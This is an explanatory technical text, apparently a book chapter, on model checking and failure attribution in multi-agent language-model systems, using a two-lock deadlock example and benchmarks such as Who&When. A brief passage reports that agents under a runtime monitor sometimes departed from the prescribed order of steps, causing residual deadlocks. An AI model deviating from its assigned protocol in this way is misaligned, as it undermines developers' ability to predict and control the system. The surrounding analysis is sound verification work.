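If n components run in parallel and each has k states, there are up to kⁿ combinations. With three phases per agent, two agents have up to 9 combinations, ten have up to 59,049 and twenty have up to about 3.5 billion. Locks make many combinations unreachable, but usually not enough to stop the growth. For example, Xia and colleagues report 336 states for three dining philosophers, about 17,000 for five and 867,000 for seven. Adding variables has the same effect as adding components, since each yes-or-no variable can double the number of states.

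This growth is called the state explosion problem. *Model Checking and the State Explosion Problem* (Clarke, Klieber and colleagues, 2012) describes model checking as a technique for systems that have finitely many states or a finite abstraction, but a finite number of states can still be far too large to search. TLC can move its data to disk when memory runs out, but *TLC Model Checker* warns that this makes it much slower and mentions a search that took several weeks. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to avoid visiting every state one by one.

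Symbolic model checking handles sets of states at once. It represents each set as a Boolean formula or as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of such a formula. In the two-lock model, the states within one step of the start are those in which neither agent is in phase 2 and at least one is in phase 0. From the formula for this set, the checker computes one for the states within two steps. For twenty agents, the formula "every agent is in phase 0 or phase 1" consists of twenty short conditions and covers more than a million states. According to *Applying Formal Methods to Networking* (2013), symbolic methods can handle designs with hundreds of state variables. They help less when the reachable states have no regular pattern, because the formula may then be almost as long as a list of the states.

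Bounded model checking looks only for short failing runs. It expresses "some run of k steps ends in a bad state" as one formula,

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀,s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁,sₖ) ∧ B(sₖ),

where I is true of the initial state, T of two states joined by an arrow, and B of a bad state. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a Boolean formula true, then looks for suitable states s₀ to sₖ. For the two-lock model, the formula has no solution at k = 1. At k = 2 it has two, which are the two counterexamples. The drawback, as *Formal Verification of Quantum Programs* (2021) puts it, is that the check covers the system only up to a certain point in time.

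Partial-order reduction avoids exploring different orders of steps when the order makes no difference. If each agent reads its instructions in five private steps before requesting a lock, these ten steps can occur in 252 orders, which pass through 36 states in total and all end in the same one. A single order passes through only 11 states. The agents' first lock requests also lead to the same state, (1,1), in either order, but the checker can't simply let the developer agent always go first, because it would then never reach (0,2), where the test-runner agent holds both locks. It has to consider what each agent might do next. The possible savings also depend on the property being checked, as *Logic Column 19* (2007) points out. If the property required the developer agent to read its instructions before the test-runner agent does, the order of the private steps would matter.

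Abstraction merges states that differ only in details. A developer who thinks that the contents of the repository have no effect on the locks can use one abstract state for all the states that differ only in those contents. The abstract model has an arrow from abstract state A to abstract state B whenever some state in A has an arrow to some state in B. It therefore includes every run of the full model, and usually extra ones. Debbi describes abstraction as the most general and flexible remedy for state explosion. However, abstraction loses information, which can produce spurious counterexamples.

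### What "no violation found" means

If the checker finds no violation, the result holds only within the limits of the search. A bounded check of the two-lock model with k = 1 would find no violation, because the deadlock is one step further away. In a model with six states, checking every length up to five steps is enough, because a run without repeated states can't be longer than that. For large models, the corresponding bound is often too high to check.

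Limits on the number of components can be just as misleading. Consider three agents and three locks, REPO, BUILD and DEPLOY. One agent takes REPO then BUILD, another takes BUILD then DEPLOY, and the third takes DEPLOY then REPO. Any two of these agents can run together without deadlock, because one of them can always get its second lock. All three can deadlock if each takes its first lock before any takes its second, and checking every pair would miss this.

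Xia and colleagues check protocols in which agents send each other messages, with a limit of three messages waiting in any channel. Their model treats a fourth message as a violation, so the limit doesn't silently remove any runs. They also reran the five hard tasks with the most channels at limits of five and seven. Four tasks passed at every limit, but the reruns add little for these, because if no channel ever contains more than three messages, a higher limit gives the checker the same states to search. At every limit, the fifth task exceeded the 300 seconds allowed, so this test gives no verdict on it. Xia and colleagues accept that the guarantee is incomplete outside their bounds, which also include the number of agents and the range of the counters.

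The way TLC saves memory adds another, usually small, risk. It stores a hash of each state it has seen, a short code computed from the state, instead of the state itself. If two states have the same hash, the search skips one of them and might miss a bad state that can only be reached through it.

A property can also hold for a useless reason. Take the rule

□(session closed → REPO free),

which requires REPO to be free whenever a user has closed the developer agent's session. The two-lock model has no step that closes a session, so the rule holds in it, even if the real agent leaves REPO locked. This is a vacuous pass. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, describes a test from Kupferman and Vardi, in which the developer makes part of the formula as hard as possible to satisfy and runs the check again. Replacing "REPO free" with "false" turns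 the rule into a demand that no session ever closes. It still passes, so the part about REPO had no effect on the verdict.

Vacuous passes used to be common in hardware verification. Chockler quotes an IBM team's finding that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The rate for AI agents may differ, but the test takes only one more run of the checker.

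Chockler also describes coverage checks, in which the developer changes one element of the model and sees whether the property now fails. If it doesn't, the property may be too weak to detect a fault there. But the result can mislead when the model contains redundancy. If a system answers a request with three grants, removing any one of them leaves the rule "every request is eventually granted" true. The check then marks all three as irrelevant, although the rule would fail if all three were removed.

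### Deciding where the fault lies

A counterexample may reveal a fault in the system, but the model, the property or an assumption about the environment may be wrong instead. The developer should find out which before changing any code.

The property is the easiest part to test. The developer describes the last state of the run in ordinary words and asks whether it would count as a failure. For example, a developer might write the invariant that whenever an agent holds BUILD, some agent holds REPO. The checker returns the run (0,0), (0,1), where the test-runner agent has taken BUILD and nobody holds REPO. This is normal work, so the invariant is wrong. The developer can also find this mistake by checking the property against logs of successful work. A correct property has to hold in all of them, but this one fails whenever the test-runner agent completes a successful round, because every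 such round passes through (0,1).

To test the model, the developer checks each step of the run against the program and its documentation to confirm that the program can take that step from that state. Recordings of the real system can also help. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Merz, 2025) presents work on comparing recorded runs with a TLA+ model, which should be able to reproduce them. If locks expire, for example, a recording may show each agent holding one lock and then one of them continuing, a step that is missing from the model. Recordings are less useful for finding steps that the model should not contain, because a step that appears in no recording may be either impossible or just rare.

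To test whether the counterexample depends on how the environment is modeled, the developer finds the steps in the run that the system does not take itself, adds an assumption that forbids one of them, and repeats the check. Suppose the model lets users close a session at any time. In the failing run, the developer agent locks REPO, the user closes the session, and REPO stays locked. If the property holds once the model forbids closing a session in phase 1, the verdict depends on that assumption. The developer then needs to check the assumption against the real system, for instance by trying to close a session at the same point. If the session closes, the assumption is false and the system has to handle the case.

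The most direct test is to replay the run on the real system. In the two-lock example, the developer pauses the developer agent after it has taken REPO, lets the test-runner agent take BUILD, and then resumes the developer agent. If both agents hang, the failure is real. Without the pause, the two requests would rarely overlap in the way that causes the hang. A replay that does not fail is less conclusive, because the timing or the starting state may have differed from the model's.

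Replay is unreliable when a language model chooses the steps, because the model may choose differently the next time, even with the same input. Xia and colleagues represent a decision such as whether to approve a draft or request a revision as a nondeterministic choice. They point out that TLC explores both options even if a particular language model would almost always pick the same one. A failing run can therefore depend on an unlikely choice. If the language model has a 1 per cent chance of making that choice in each replay, 100 replays have about a 37 per cent chance of missing it. Long runs are also hard to reproduce. If a run needs ten choices and the language model makes each with a probability of 90 per cent, only about 35 per cent of replays will follow the whole run.

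The agents may also deviate from the counterexample in ways that the model does not include. In TraceFix, a monitor rejects any attempt to use a lock or channel outside the agreed protocol, but it does not enforce the order of the steps. A replay could therefore end in a different failure, which would be worth investigating but would not confirm the original one.

The developer can test the rest of the system separately by replacing the language model with a script that returns exactly the actions in the counterexample, while keeping the real tools and lock service. This makes the replay repeatable and shows whether the rest of the system can fail when the agents act this way. To check whether the language model would choose those actions, the developer can sample its answers many times at the decisive point, but even 300 samples without the action are compatible with a probability of about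 1 per cent. If the failure would be serious, it is safer to assume that the language model can make that choice.

### Removing a spurious counterexample by refinement

When an abstraction produces a spurious counterexample, the checker can often rule it out automatically using counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). As Debbi describes it, the checker first builds an abstract model and checks the property on it. If the property holds there, it also holds in the full model, at least for requirements about every run. If the checker finds a counterexample, it tries to follow the same run in the full model. If it can, the failure is genuine in the full model. Otherwise, the checker adds detail to the abstract model to exclude the run and starts again.

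In the version of the two-lock example where each agent requests its first lock only when both locks are free, the full model has four variables: the two phases d and t, the holder of REPO and the holder of BUILD. The abstract model starts with only d and t. Because it omits the lock holders, it allows an agent to take a lock at any time.

| Variables in the abstract model | Counterexample | Attempt to follow it in the full model |
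|---|---|---|
| d, t | (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) | fails at the last step: the test-runner agent waits because REPO is not free |
| d, t, holder of REPO | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) | fails at the last step: the developer agent waits because BUILD is not free |
| d, t, holder of REPO, holder of BUILD | none | not needed: the property holds |

In each round, the full model blocks the last step because of a variable that the abstract model omits, so the checker adds that variable. Adding the holder of REPO removes the run in which the developer agent moves first. The run in which the test-runner agent moves first remains, because the abstract model still omits the holder of BUILD. Once the abstract model includes both locks, (1,1) is unreachable.

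Here the refinement saves nothing because it ends with the full model. It would save work if the full model also contained details that the checker never needed to add, such as ten yes-or-no facts about the files in the repository. With those facts, the full model could have up to 1,024 times as many states, but the same two refinements would still be enough.

The table uses the invariant that the agents are never both in phase 1. A search for states without successors would have missed (1,1) in the initial abstract model, even if the real agents could deadlock there, because that model lets the developer agent take BUILD whether or not it is free. The extra steps that make an abstraction safe for checking invariants can hide deadlocks from such a search.

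CEGAR compares an abstract model with a fuller model, not with the real system, so the developer still has to compare the fuller model with the program. If the real agents check the locks and send their requests a moment later, they can still deadlock, but CEGAR rejects both counterexamples as spurious because the fuller model treats checking a lock and taking it as a single step.

### Counterexamples that are not single finite runs

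For a liveness property, such as the requirement that the developer agent obtain both locks infinitely often, the checker returns a finite run followed by a loop as a counterexample. One counterexample repeats (0,0), (0,1), (0,2) forever. Another goes from (0,0) through (1,0) to (1,1), where it repeats a self-loop forever. Whenever the property fails in a finite model, a counterexample of this form exists, because an infinite run must revisit some state.

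To find the loop, the checker combines the model with a Büchi automaton, which accepts infinite runs that pass through an accepting state infinitely often. For this requirement, the automaton can move to an accepting state at any time, but can stay there only as long as the developer agent does not reach phase 2. The checker searches for a reachable pair of states, one from the model and one from the automaton, that includes the accepting state and has a path back to itself. The model checker SPIN uses a common algorithm in which one depth-first search finds reachable pairs that include the accepting state, and a second search, nested inside the first, looks for a path back.

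Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before trying others, so it may return a long counterexample even when a short one exists. Debbi reports that polynomial-time algorithms can find the shortest counterexample for an ordinary Büchi automaton, but that memory is the main obstacle. When the loop has to visit several different sets of states, finding the shortest counterexample is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

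A loop such as (0,0), (0,1), (0,2) can be spurious because the real scheduler would give the developer agent a turn. The developer can exclude this loop by assuming strong fairness, which requires an agent to move eventually if it can move at infinitely many points in the run. Weak fairness is not enough because it requires this only if the agent can move at every point from some point on, and the developer agent cannot take REPO in (0,2). The counterexample that ends in (1,1) remains under either assumption, since neither agent can move there.

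Xia and colleagues do not check liveness. They argue that agent protocols often contain valid business loops, such as a reviewer who may reject a draft indefinitely, and that requiring every run to finish would rule out correct protocols. This is a reasonable objection to requiring termination, but it does not apply to every liveness property. A developer can still require that an agent waiting for a lock eventually gets it, and their check would not detect a violation of that requirement.

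For some requirements, a path with a loop is not enough to show a violation. If a requirement is that the same one of two conditions holds on every run, showing a violation may take two runs, one that breaks each condition. Debbi describes tree-shaped counterexamples for such cases. If the requirement is that an agent can still change the password after some step, a violation means that no continuation includes the change, which a single run cannot show.

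Limits on probability also need a different kind of counterexample, one that may consist of several runs. These limits apply to models whose arrows have probabilities, such as a Markov chain estimated from recorded runs. Suppose the probability of reaching the deadlock must be at most 0.10, and three runs lead to it, with probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02. The two most probable runs total only 0.09, but all three total 0.11, so the counterexample is the set of three runs. Their probabilities can be added because each run ends when it first reaches the deadlock, so no run is the beginning of another.

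Many sets of runs may exceed the limit. In an example from Debbi with a limit of 0.5, five runs lead to the bad outcome, with a total probability of 0.81. The most probable run has a probability of 0.25. Two sets of three runs also exceed the limit, with totals of 0.52 and 0.60. Debbi calls the set with 0.60 the most indicative, because no counterexample has fewer runs and no other of the same size has a higher total. To find such a set, a tool can start with the most probable run and add the next most probable until the total passes the limit. This is equivalent to finding shortest paths when each arrow's length is the negative logarithm of its probability.

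The set can become too large to read. If the two agents have one chance in a thousand of deadlocking in each round, the probability that they deadlock at some point exceeds 0.10 after 106 rounds. A list of runs would need a separate entry for a deadlock in each round from 1 to 106, even though all of them have the same cause. An alternative is a critical subsystem, a part of the model whose states and arrows are enough by themselves to exceed the limit. Here, a few states and the loop back to (0,0) can replace the whole list. According to Debbi, the probabilistic model checkers PRISM and MRMC had no built-in way to produce counterexamples in 2018, and developers used add-on tools such as DiPro and COMICS.

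To test whether a probabilistic counterexample is real, the developer has to check its probabilities as well as its steps. All three runs in the example with the limit of 0.10 may be possible in the real system, but if the run estimated at 0.06 actually has a probability of 0.04, the total falls to 0.09 and the system meets the requirement. When the result is this close to the limit, the developer needs more recordings before deciding there is a fault to repair.

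## Why the failing run does not name the responsible component

Once a replay has confirmed that a failure is real, the developer has to decide what to change. The counterexample shows which component moved at each step, but the last step is often a poor guide to the fault, and the rest of the run may not identify it either. In the two-lock run, the test-runner agent moved last, taking BUILD while the developer agent held REPO, but that doesn't establish that the test-runner is at fault.

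### Failures that surface late

Suppose each agent does ten steps of private work, such as reading files, between its two lock requests. The deadlock is certain as soon as both agents hold their first locks, but each agent keeps working until it needs its second. Every counterexample now has 22 steps, and the last 10 to 20 of them come after the deadlock is certain. A developer who reads backwards from the end has to go through all of this private work before reaching the step that made the deadlock certain.

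Xia and colleagues describe a longer case, Task 3H, in which seven agents write a survey paper. Four researcher agents each cover a subtopic, a data analyst agent produces their figures, a reviewer agent accepts sections or sends them back, and an editor agent assembles the paper. TLC found a deadlock and returned a run of 97 steps. The analyst answers each researcher's first request for data and then terminates. The reviewer asks one researcher, D, for a revision, and D sends a new request that the terminated analyst will never read. D waits for the figures, the reviewer waits for D's new version, and the editor waits for the reviewer's approval.

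In the last state of the run, three agents are waiting, but the analyst is not one of them because it has already finished. The developer has to find it by tracing the waits back from the editor to the reviewer, then to D, and then to the analyst. Xia and colleagues fixed the failure by changing the analyst, which now keeps accepting requests until every researcher is done.

The reviewer's decision to send back D's section came after the analyst's exit, though, and it probably mattered too. If the reviewer had accepted the section, D would have needed no new figures and this deadlock would not have happened. Blaming the last avoidable step would therefore mean blaming the reviewer, even though sending sections back is part of a reviewer's job.

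### Several changes that each work alone

Each agent in the two-lock example can take its locks in either order, which gives four combinations.

| Developer agent takes | Test-runner agent takes | Deadlock possible? |
|---|---|---|
| REPO, then BUILD | BUILD, then REPO | yes (the original system) |
| BUILD, then REPO | BUILD, then REPO | no |
| REPO, then BUILD | REPO, then BUILD | no |
| BUILD, then REPO | REPO, then BUILD | yes |

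If both agents use the same order, they compete for the same first lock. The agent that gets it can always get the second lock, so the agents can never both be in phase 1. The model then has five reachable states instead of six. If both agents reverse their order, the deadlock returns with the locks swapped.

If different teams maintain the two agents, each team could read the same counterexample, confirm that reversing its own agent's order removes the deadlock, and make the change. Both teams would have tested their fix correctly, but with both orders reversed, the combined system would still deadlock.

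The failure would have gone away if either agent had used the other's order, so the run does not single out one agent as responsible. The fault is the mismatch between the two orders, each of which is fine by itself. To choose between the two repairs, the developer needs information from outside the run. For example, if a third agent already takes REPO before BUILD, the other two should do the same.

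### Choices that no agent makes

Another way to look for the responsible component is to find the states where the run could have gone differently and check which component made the choice. The two-lock run has two such states. In (0,0) either agent can take its first lock, and in (1,0) either agent can take BUILD. Each agent has only one possible step in each of these states, so the only choice is which agent moves, and the scheduler makes that choice.

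The practical repair is to change the lock order in one of the agents. The run never shows this order as a choice, because it is fixed in the model being checked. The scheduler is also responsible in a sense, since the deadlock would not have happened if the developer agent had moved again in (1,0). But in a real deployment, the order of the requests may depend on network delays and language model response times, which the developer can hardly control.

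The developer therefore partly decides what counts as a choice. In the version of the model where a language model picks the lock order, the run also contains each agent's choice of its first lock. The same failure then seems to involve the agents' decisions, although the real system has not changed.

The choice that leads to the failure can also come from the environment, as when a user closes a session and REPO stays locked. Users are free to close sessions, so the repair is again up to the developer.

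### One run out of many

The breadth-first search described earlier returned the run through (1,0) because it put (1,0) in its queue before (0,1). With the opposite order, it would have returned the mirror image:

(0,0), (0,1), (1,1).

In this run, the test-runner agent takes BUILD first, and the developer agent completes the deadlock by taking REPO. Both runs have two steps, so asking for the shortest one doesn't favor either. A developer who blames the last agent to move would suspect the test-runner agent in one run and the developer agent in the other, because a program listed two states in a different order.

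Examining every counterexample would avoid this bias, but there can be far too many. In the version with ten steps of private work, each agent takes 11 steps before the deadlock, and their steps can interleave in any order. This gives 705,432 counterexamples of 22 steps each. By symmetry, half of them end with a step by the developer agent.

A single run may also not show a second fault. After Xia and colleagues repaired the analyst in Task 3H, they had to make a similar repair to the reviewer, which could also stop too early. The 97-step run did not show this fault because the reviewer was still waiting when the run ended.

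### States without a matching line of code

Even when the developer knows which state matters, there may be no line of code to correct. State (1,0) combines positions in two programs. It traces back to a line in the developer agent that requests REPO and a line in the test-runner agent that requests BUILD. Both lines are correct, and the problem arises only from their order relative to the other requests.

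In Task 3H, the fault is that the analyst's protocol has no branch for a request that arrives after a revision. A run can only show steps that exist in the model, so the developer has to notice that the analyst should have done something its protocol did not include.

A learned component makes this harder. If a language model decides which lock to take first, the decision depends on its prompt, the conversation so far and billions of trained parameters. No single parameter holds the lock order, so the developer can only change the prompt, train the model further or restrict its tools. Further training may also change behaviour unrelated to locks. The prompt is the closest thing to source code, but a language model may not follow it. Xia and colleagues attribute the deadlocks that remained under their monitor to agents departing from the prescribed order of steps.

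### Forward responsibility, backward responsibility and blame

Some of the confusion arises because "responsible" has more than one meaning. Baier and colleagues distinguish forward responsibility, which depends only on the model, from backward responsibility, which also depends on a particular counterexample.

In one railway example, a train reaches switch s₁, which sends it to either s₂ or s₃. Each of these can send it to its destination or onto an unfinished line, where it has an accident. Before any train has run, s₂ and s₃ have the same forward responsibility because the network is symmetrical. If a train then has an accident after passing s₁ and s₂, it makes sense to assign more backward responsibility to s₂ than to s₃, which the train never reached.

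The two-lock model has the same symmetry. States (1,0) and (0,1) each have one arrow into the deadlock and one that avoids it, so they have equal forward responsibility for it. The counterexample through (1,0) gives that state more backward responsibility than (0,1), and the mirror-image counterexample reverses the order.

Forward responsibility is useful in a design review, where the developer wants to know which parts of the system could affect the property. Backward responsibility is better for explaining an incident. But when the run comes from a model checker, the responsibility it assigns depends on which of many possible runs the checker happened to return.

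Both are causal notions, and neither determines who deserves blame. Baier and colleagues leave moral considerations out of their definition and contrast it with blameworthiness, which Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner defined in 2018 to capture the moral responsibility of agents. The analyst in Task 3H helped cause the deadlock by following its protocol. If anyone is to blame, it is the protocol's designer, which in this case was another language model. Judging a designer also requires knowing what the designer could have foreseen and had a duty to check, and a transition system normally doesn't include that information.

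### Naming the culprit from an agent log

Many developers of agent teams have no formal model, only a log of what the agents did. Several research groups have tested whether a language model can use such a log to identify the agent and the step at fault.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test, Who&When. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems that tried to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have 5 to 130 steps.

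Three experts labelled each failure with a decisive error, a mistaken action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, assuming that the later steps adjusted to it. Because a log can contain several such errors, the earliest one counts. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels and settled these by discussion.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5 per cent of cases, and the best method for identifying the step was right in 14.2 per cent. When GPT-4o read a short log all at once, it found the right step less often than random guessing, which succeeds 19 per cent of the time. Accuracy also fell as logs got longer, and was close to zero for all three methods on logs of 93 to 130 steps, a range that includes the Task 3H run.

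Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them, including Claude Opus 5, on Who&When. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark built from 220 failed runs of three systems. Its logs also include each agent's input, and the systems can be rerun.

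| Test | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best methods with GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | 53.5 | 14.2 |
| Who&When, short logs, Claude Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.7 | 50.8 |
| Who&When, long logs, Claude Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | 82.1 | 35.7 |
| TraceElephant, log only (Chen and colleagues) | 65.9 | 30.3 |
| TraceElephant, log and re-execution (Chen and colleagues) | 66.7 | 33.3 |

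The figures for Claude Opus 5 are imprecise because they appear to come from test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs. One long log changes the long-log score by 3.6 percentage points. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.3 per cent on steps in the long logs, which means it got one more log right than Opus 5. But the improvement over GPT-4o is too large to be a result of this imprecision.

Naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step, and it can make a judge seem to understand a failure when it does not. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8 per cent of the long logs but the right step in only 6.9 per cent, and concludes that a judge often blames the right agent for the wrong reason. Such answers may still help a developer who has many logs. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods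 correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made the most decisive errors overall. This tells a developer which agent to work on, though not what went wrong in a particular run.

Small models may also contain information that doesn't appear in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. On the short logs, it found the right step in 47.6 per cent of cases, compared with 14.3 per cent for the best prompt. But the classifier learned from labelled logs in the same benchmark, so it may partly have picked up where in a log the labels tend to fall.

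### Whether there is a right answer to find

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the low scores reflect the benchmarks more than the models. Three experts marked every step they thought contributed to the failure in each of 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three agreed on only 16.2 per cent, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one. In one example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another would also accept writing code first. They blame different steps because they have different successful runs in mind.

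The two-lock table supports In and colleagues' main point, since two experts who blame different agents could both be right. But they go too far in concluding that the earlier results do not reflect any lack of ability in the models. They measure how closely a model's ranking of steps matches the experts' ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the long logs, the best single model scored 0.44 and a random ranking scored 0.13, so the model did clearly better than chance but still disagreed with the experts a lot. Even a close match would not show that changing the top-ranked step repairs the system.

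Chen and colleagues choose the step differently. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is supposed to check facts but misses it, they assign the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then. Zhang and colleagues' rule would normally assign it to the earlier agent. The same log could therefore get different labels in two careful benchmarks. Chen and colleagues' rule also depends on what each agent was supposed to do, which makes it closer to blame than to causal responsibility.

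Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, does not rely on experts to reconstruct the cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes the benchmark as 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. Runs were kept only if they then failed, which guarantees that the inserted error made a difference. However, the insertion can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the benchmark the agent's log contains no reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning finds the error 99.7 per cent of the time, without any understanding of the failure. The design also suits failures with one wrong step, so it does not fit the two-lock deadlock, which has none.

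### What a log cannot answer

A log and a counterexample both list steps that end in a failure, but a log contains no information about the other steps the system could have taken. A counterexample comes with a model, so the developer can go to any state in the run, look up the other possible steps, and use the checker to find out whether every continuation from there fails.

A poor attribution score may come from a weak method or from a log with too little information, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CatchBench*. On 126 short logs from Who&When, the methods they tested ranked the right step first in 4.8 to 45.2 per cent of cases, compared with 11.9 per cent for random choice. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures cannot be attributed reliably from the agents' outputs alone. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system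 from their own logs, accuracy in identifying the right step fell from 30 to 17 per cent.

Running the system again is the nearest substitute for querying a model. In TraceElephant, a method can restart the system from a suspected step and test the effect of changing it. This raised accuracy at identifying the faulty step by only three percentage points. One likely difficulty is that replays with language models vary, so a run that succeeds after a change might have succeeded without it.

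Re-execution is also slow for rare failures. Each row of the two-lock table takes one check of a model with at most six states. If real agents deadlock once in a thousand rounds, the developer would need to run about 3,000 rounds without a deadlock to support a single "no" in the table, and even then a system that still had the fault would pass this test one time in twenty.

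## Finding causes by comparing runs and changing events

A developer who has a model can ask what change would have prevented the failure. Several procedures can be used to find such a change, but they alter different things, such as the order of steps, single values or the behaviour of whole components, so their results can differ for the same failure.

| Method | What the developer needs | What it returns |
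|---|---|---|
| Subtracting passing runs | a failing run and the states the checker has explored | steps that occur in no passing run |
| Delta debugging | a failing case, a passing case and a repeatable test | a small difference that separates the two |
| Nearest passing run | a model and a failing run | the most similar passing run and its differences |
| Weakest preconditions | a failing run | the steps that make the failure unavoidable on that path |
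| Halpern-Pearl causality | a failing run and the violated formula | the values that caused the violation |
| Component-set tests | a failing run and a specification of each component | sets of components that could have prevented or produced the failure |
| Causality checking | a model with its failing and passing runs | combinations of events, with their order where it matters |
| Temporal causality | a model and an observed run | a temporal formula that describes the cause |

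### Steps that occur in no passing run

A checker that finds a failure has usually explored many passing runs as well. Ball, Naik and Rajamani (2003), in *From Symptom to Cause*, use them as follows:

1. Run the checker and take the failing run.
2. Work backwards from the states in which the property holds, and collect every step that lies on a passing run.
3. Report the steps of the failing run that are not in this collection as the likely cause.
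4. Block those steps and run the checker again to look for failures with other causes.

In their example, a program must alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. An if statement releases the lock in one branch but not in the other. Every run through the second branch fails, so the algorithm reports that branch. The mistake is a missing statement, which cannot appear in any run, but comparing runs still leads the developer to where it belongs.

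Ball and colleagues built this into SLAM, Microsoft's model checker for C programs, and checked 30 Windows device drivers. SLAM reported 15 failing runs. In 11 of them, which were 44 to 248 steps long, the algorithm isolated between one and seven steps, and the researchers confirmed by hand that these were the real cause. In three others, it returned nothing because every line of the failing run also occurred in some passing run. In the last one, the abstract model contained a passing run that the real program could not perform, which hid the cause.

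The two-lock example has the same problem as those three runs. In the failing run (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), the developer agent requests REPO and the test-runner agent requests BUILD. The lines of code that make these requests also run in every successful round, so comparing lines finds no difference. Comparing complete states does find one, because no passing run contains the transition from (1,0) to (1,1).

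Ball and colleagues also describe this variant, which has the drawback of also reporting everything after the cause. In the version with private work between the lock requests, it reports the step that made the deadlock certain and all the private work after it, so the developer should start with the first step on the list. If the developer then blocks the arrow and searches again, the search finds the mirror-image run through (0,1), which results in two reports about one mismatch between lock orders.

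### Delta debugging

Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller introduced in 1999, starts with one passing case and one failing case and narrows the difference between them. In Ball and colleagues' version, the passing case is a program that works, and the failing case is the same program with a list of changes applied. The procedure applies some of the changes, runs the program and uses the outcome to decide which changes to try next. If one of eight changes is responsible, halving the list each time finds it in three tests. If the failure needs two changes together, the program may pass with either half of the list alone, and the procedure has to try smaller groups in different combinations.

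Later work applied the same idea to the order in which threads run. Suppose that the developer agent takes REPO in its first step, works privately for ten steps, takes BUILD in its twelfth and releases both locks in its thirteenth. In a failing run, the test-runner agent takes BUILD after the developer agent's fifth step. In a passing run, it takes BUILD after the thirteenth. The developer replays the run with the test-runner agent's request at points in between:

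| Test-runner agent requests BUILD after step | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 9 | deadlock |
| 11 | deadlock |
| 12 | no deadlock; the request waits |

Three replays show that the outcome changes at the developer agent's twelfth step, its request for BUILD. If the developer had started from a different passing run, one in which the test-runner agent finishes first, the search would have ended at the test-runner agent's request for REPO.

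Delta debugging needs a test that gives the same result every time, but a rare deadlock occurs only in some runs. The developer can instead use the model checker as the test, so that it searches all interleavings for each combination of changes rather than relying on a single run.

Another version compares variable values at certain points in a passing and a failing run. According to *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics* (Groce, Chaki and colleagues, 2006), the user must choose these points, and the method does not guarantee the smallest difference and can produce runs that the program could not perform.

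### The nearest passing run

Groce and colleagues compute the passing run instead of relying on one that the developer happens to have. They base this on the philosopher David Lewis's account of causes. For Lewis, an effect depends on a cause if the effect is also absent from the situations that are most like the real one but lack the cause. Groce and colleagues replace situations with runs of a program and measure how alike two runs are. If a run a gives the variables the values a₁, …, aₙ and a run b gives them b₁, …, bₙ, the distance is

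d(a, b) = the number of positions i at which aᵢ ≠ bᵢ.

The tool explain works with CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs. When CBMC finds a run that violates a property, another solver looks for a run that satisfies the property and is as close as possible to the failing one.

In the two-lock model, the variables are the two phases d and t after each step. Only two passing runs have two steps.

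| Run | (d, t) after step 1 | (d, t) after step 2 | Distance from the failing run |
|---|---|---|---|
| failing run | (1,0) | (1,1) | 0 |
| developer agent moves twice | (1,0) | (2,0) | 2 |
| test-runner agent moves twice | (0,1) | (0,2) | 4 |

The nearest passing run is the one in which the developer agent moves twice. It differs from the failing run in the final values of d and t.

The tool then removes differences that are not needed to satisfy the property, a step that Groce and colleagues call Δ-slicing. The invariant forbids only the combination d = 1 and t = 1, so changing either value is enough, and the slice contains just one of the two changes. Changing d alone gives the state (2,1), which is unreachable, but the tool uses this state only to select differences and does not show it to the developer as a run.

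This answer is correct but not very useful, because it only means that the scheduler should have let the developer agent move again. Groce and colleagues had a similar problem with a 173-line component of TCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The violated rule had the form "if A, then not B". The passing run closest to the failing one had a different input that made A false, which satisfied the rule but did not help locate the fault. After they added the assumption that A holds, the first computed value that differed between the runs was on the faulty line, where the program used > instead of ≥.

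They analysed five faulty versions of the component in this way, and only one gave a useful explanation without an added assumption. For three of the others, a tool could have generated the assumption from the form of the rule. The last also needed the assumption that TCAS was switched on, and choosing that assumption requires knowledge of the system.

The developer of the two agents can add assumptions too. Suppose the model also has a variable for each agent's lock order, and a refused request counts as a step that leaves the phases unchanged. If the developer assumes that the developer agent moves first and the test-runner agent second, only two passing runs remain, both with distance 2. The developer agent's lock order is different in one run, and the test-runner agent's is different in the other. In both, the test-runner agent ends in phase 0 instead of phase 1.

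When several runs are equally near, the tool picks one arbitrarily. A developer who looked only at that run could easily conclude that one particular agent was at fault.

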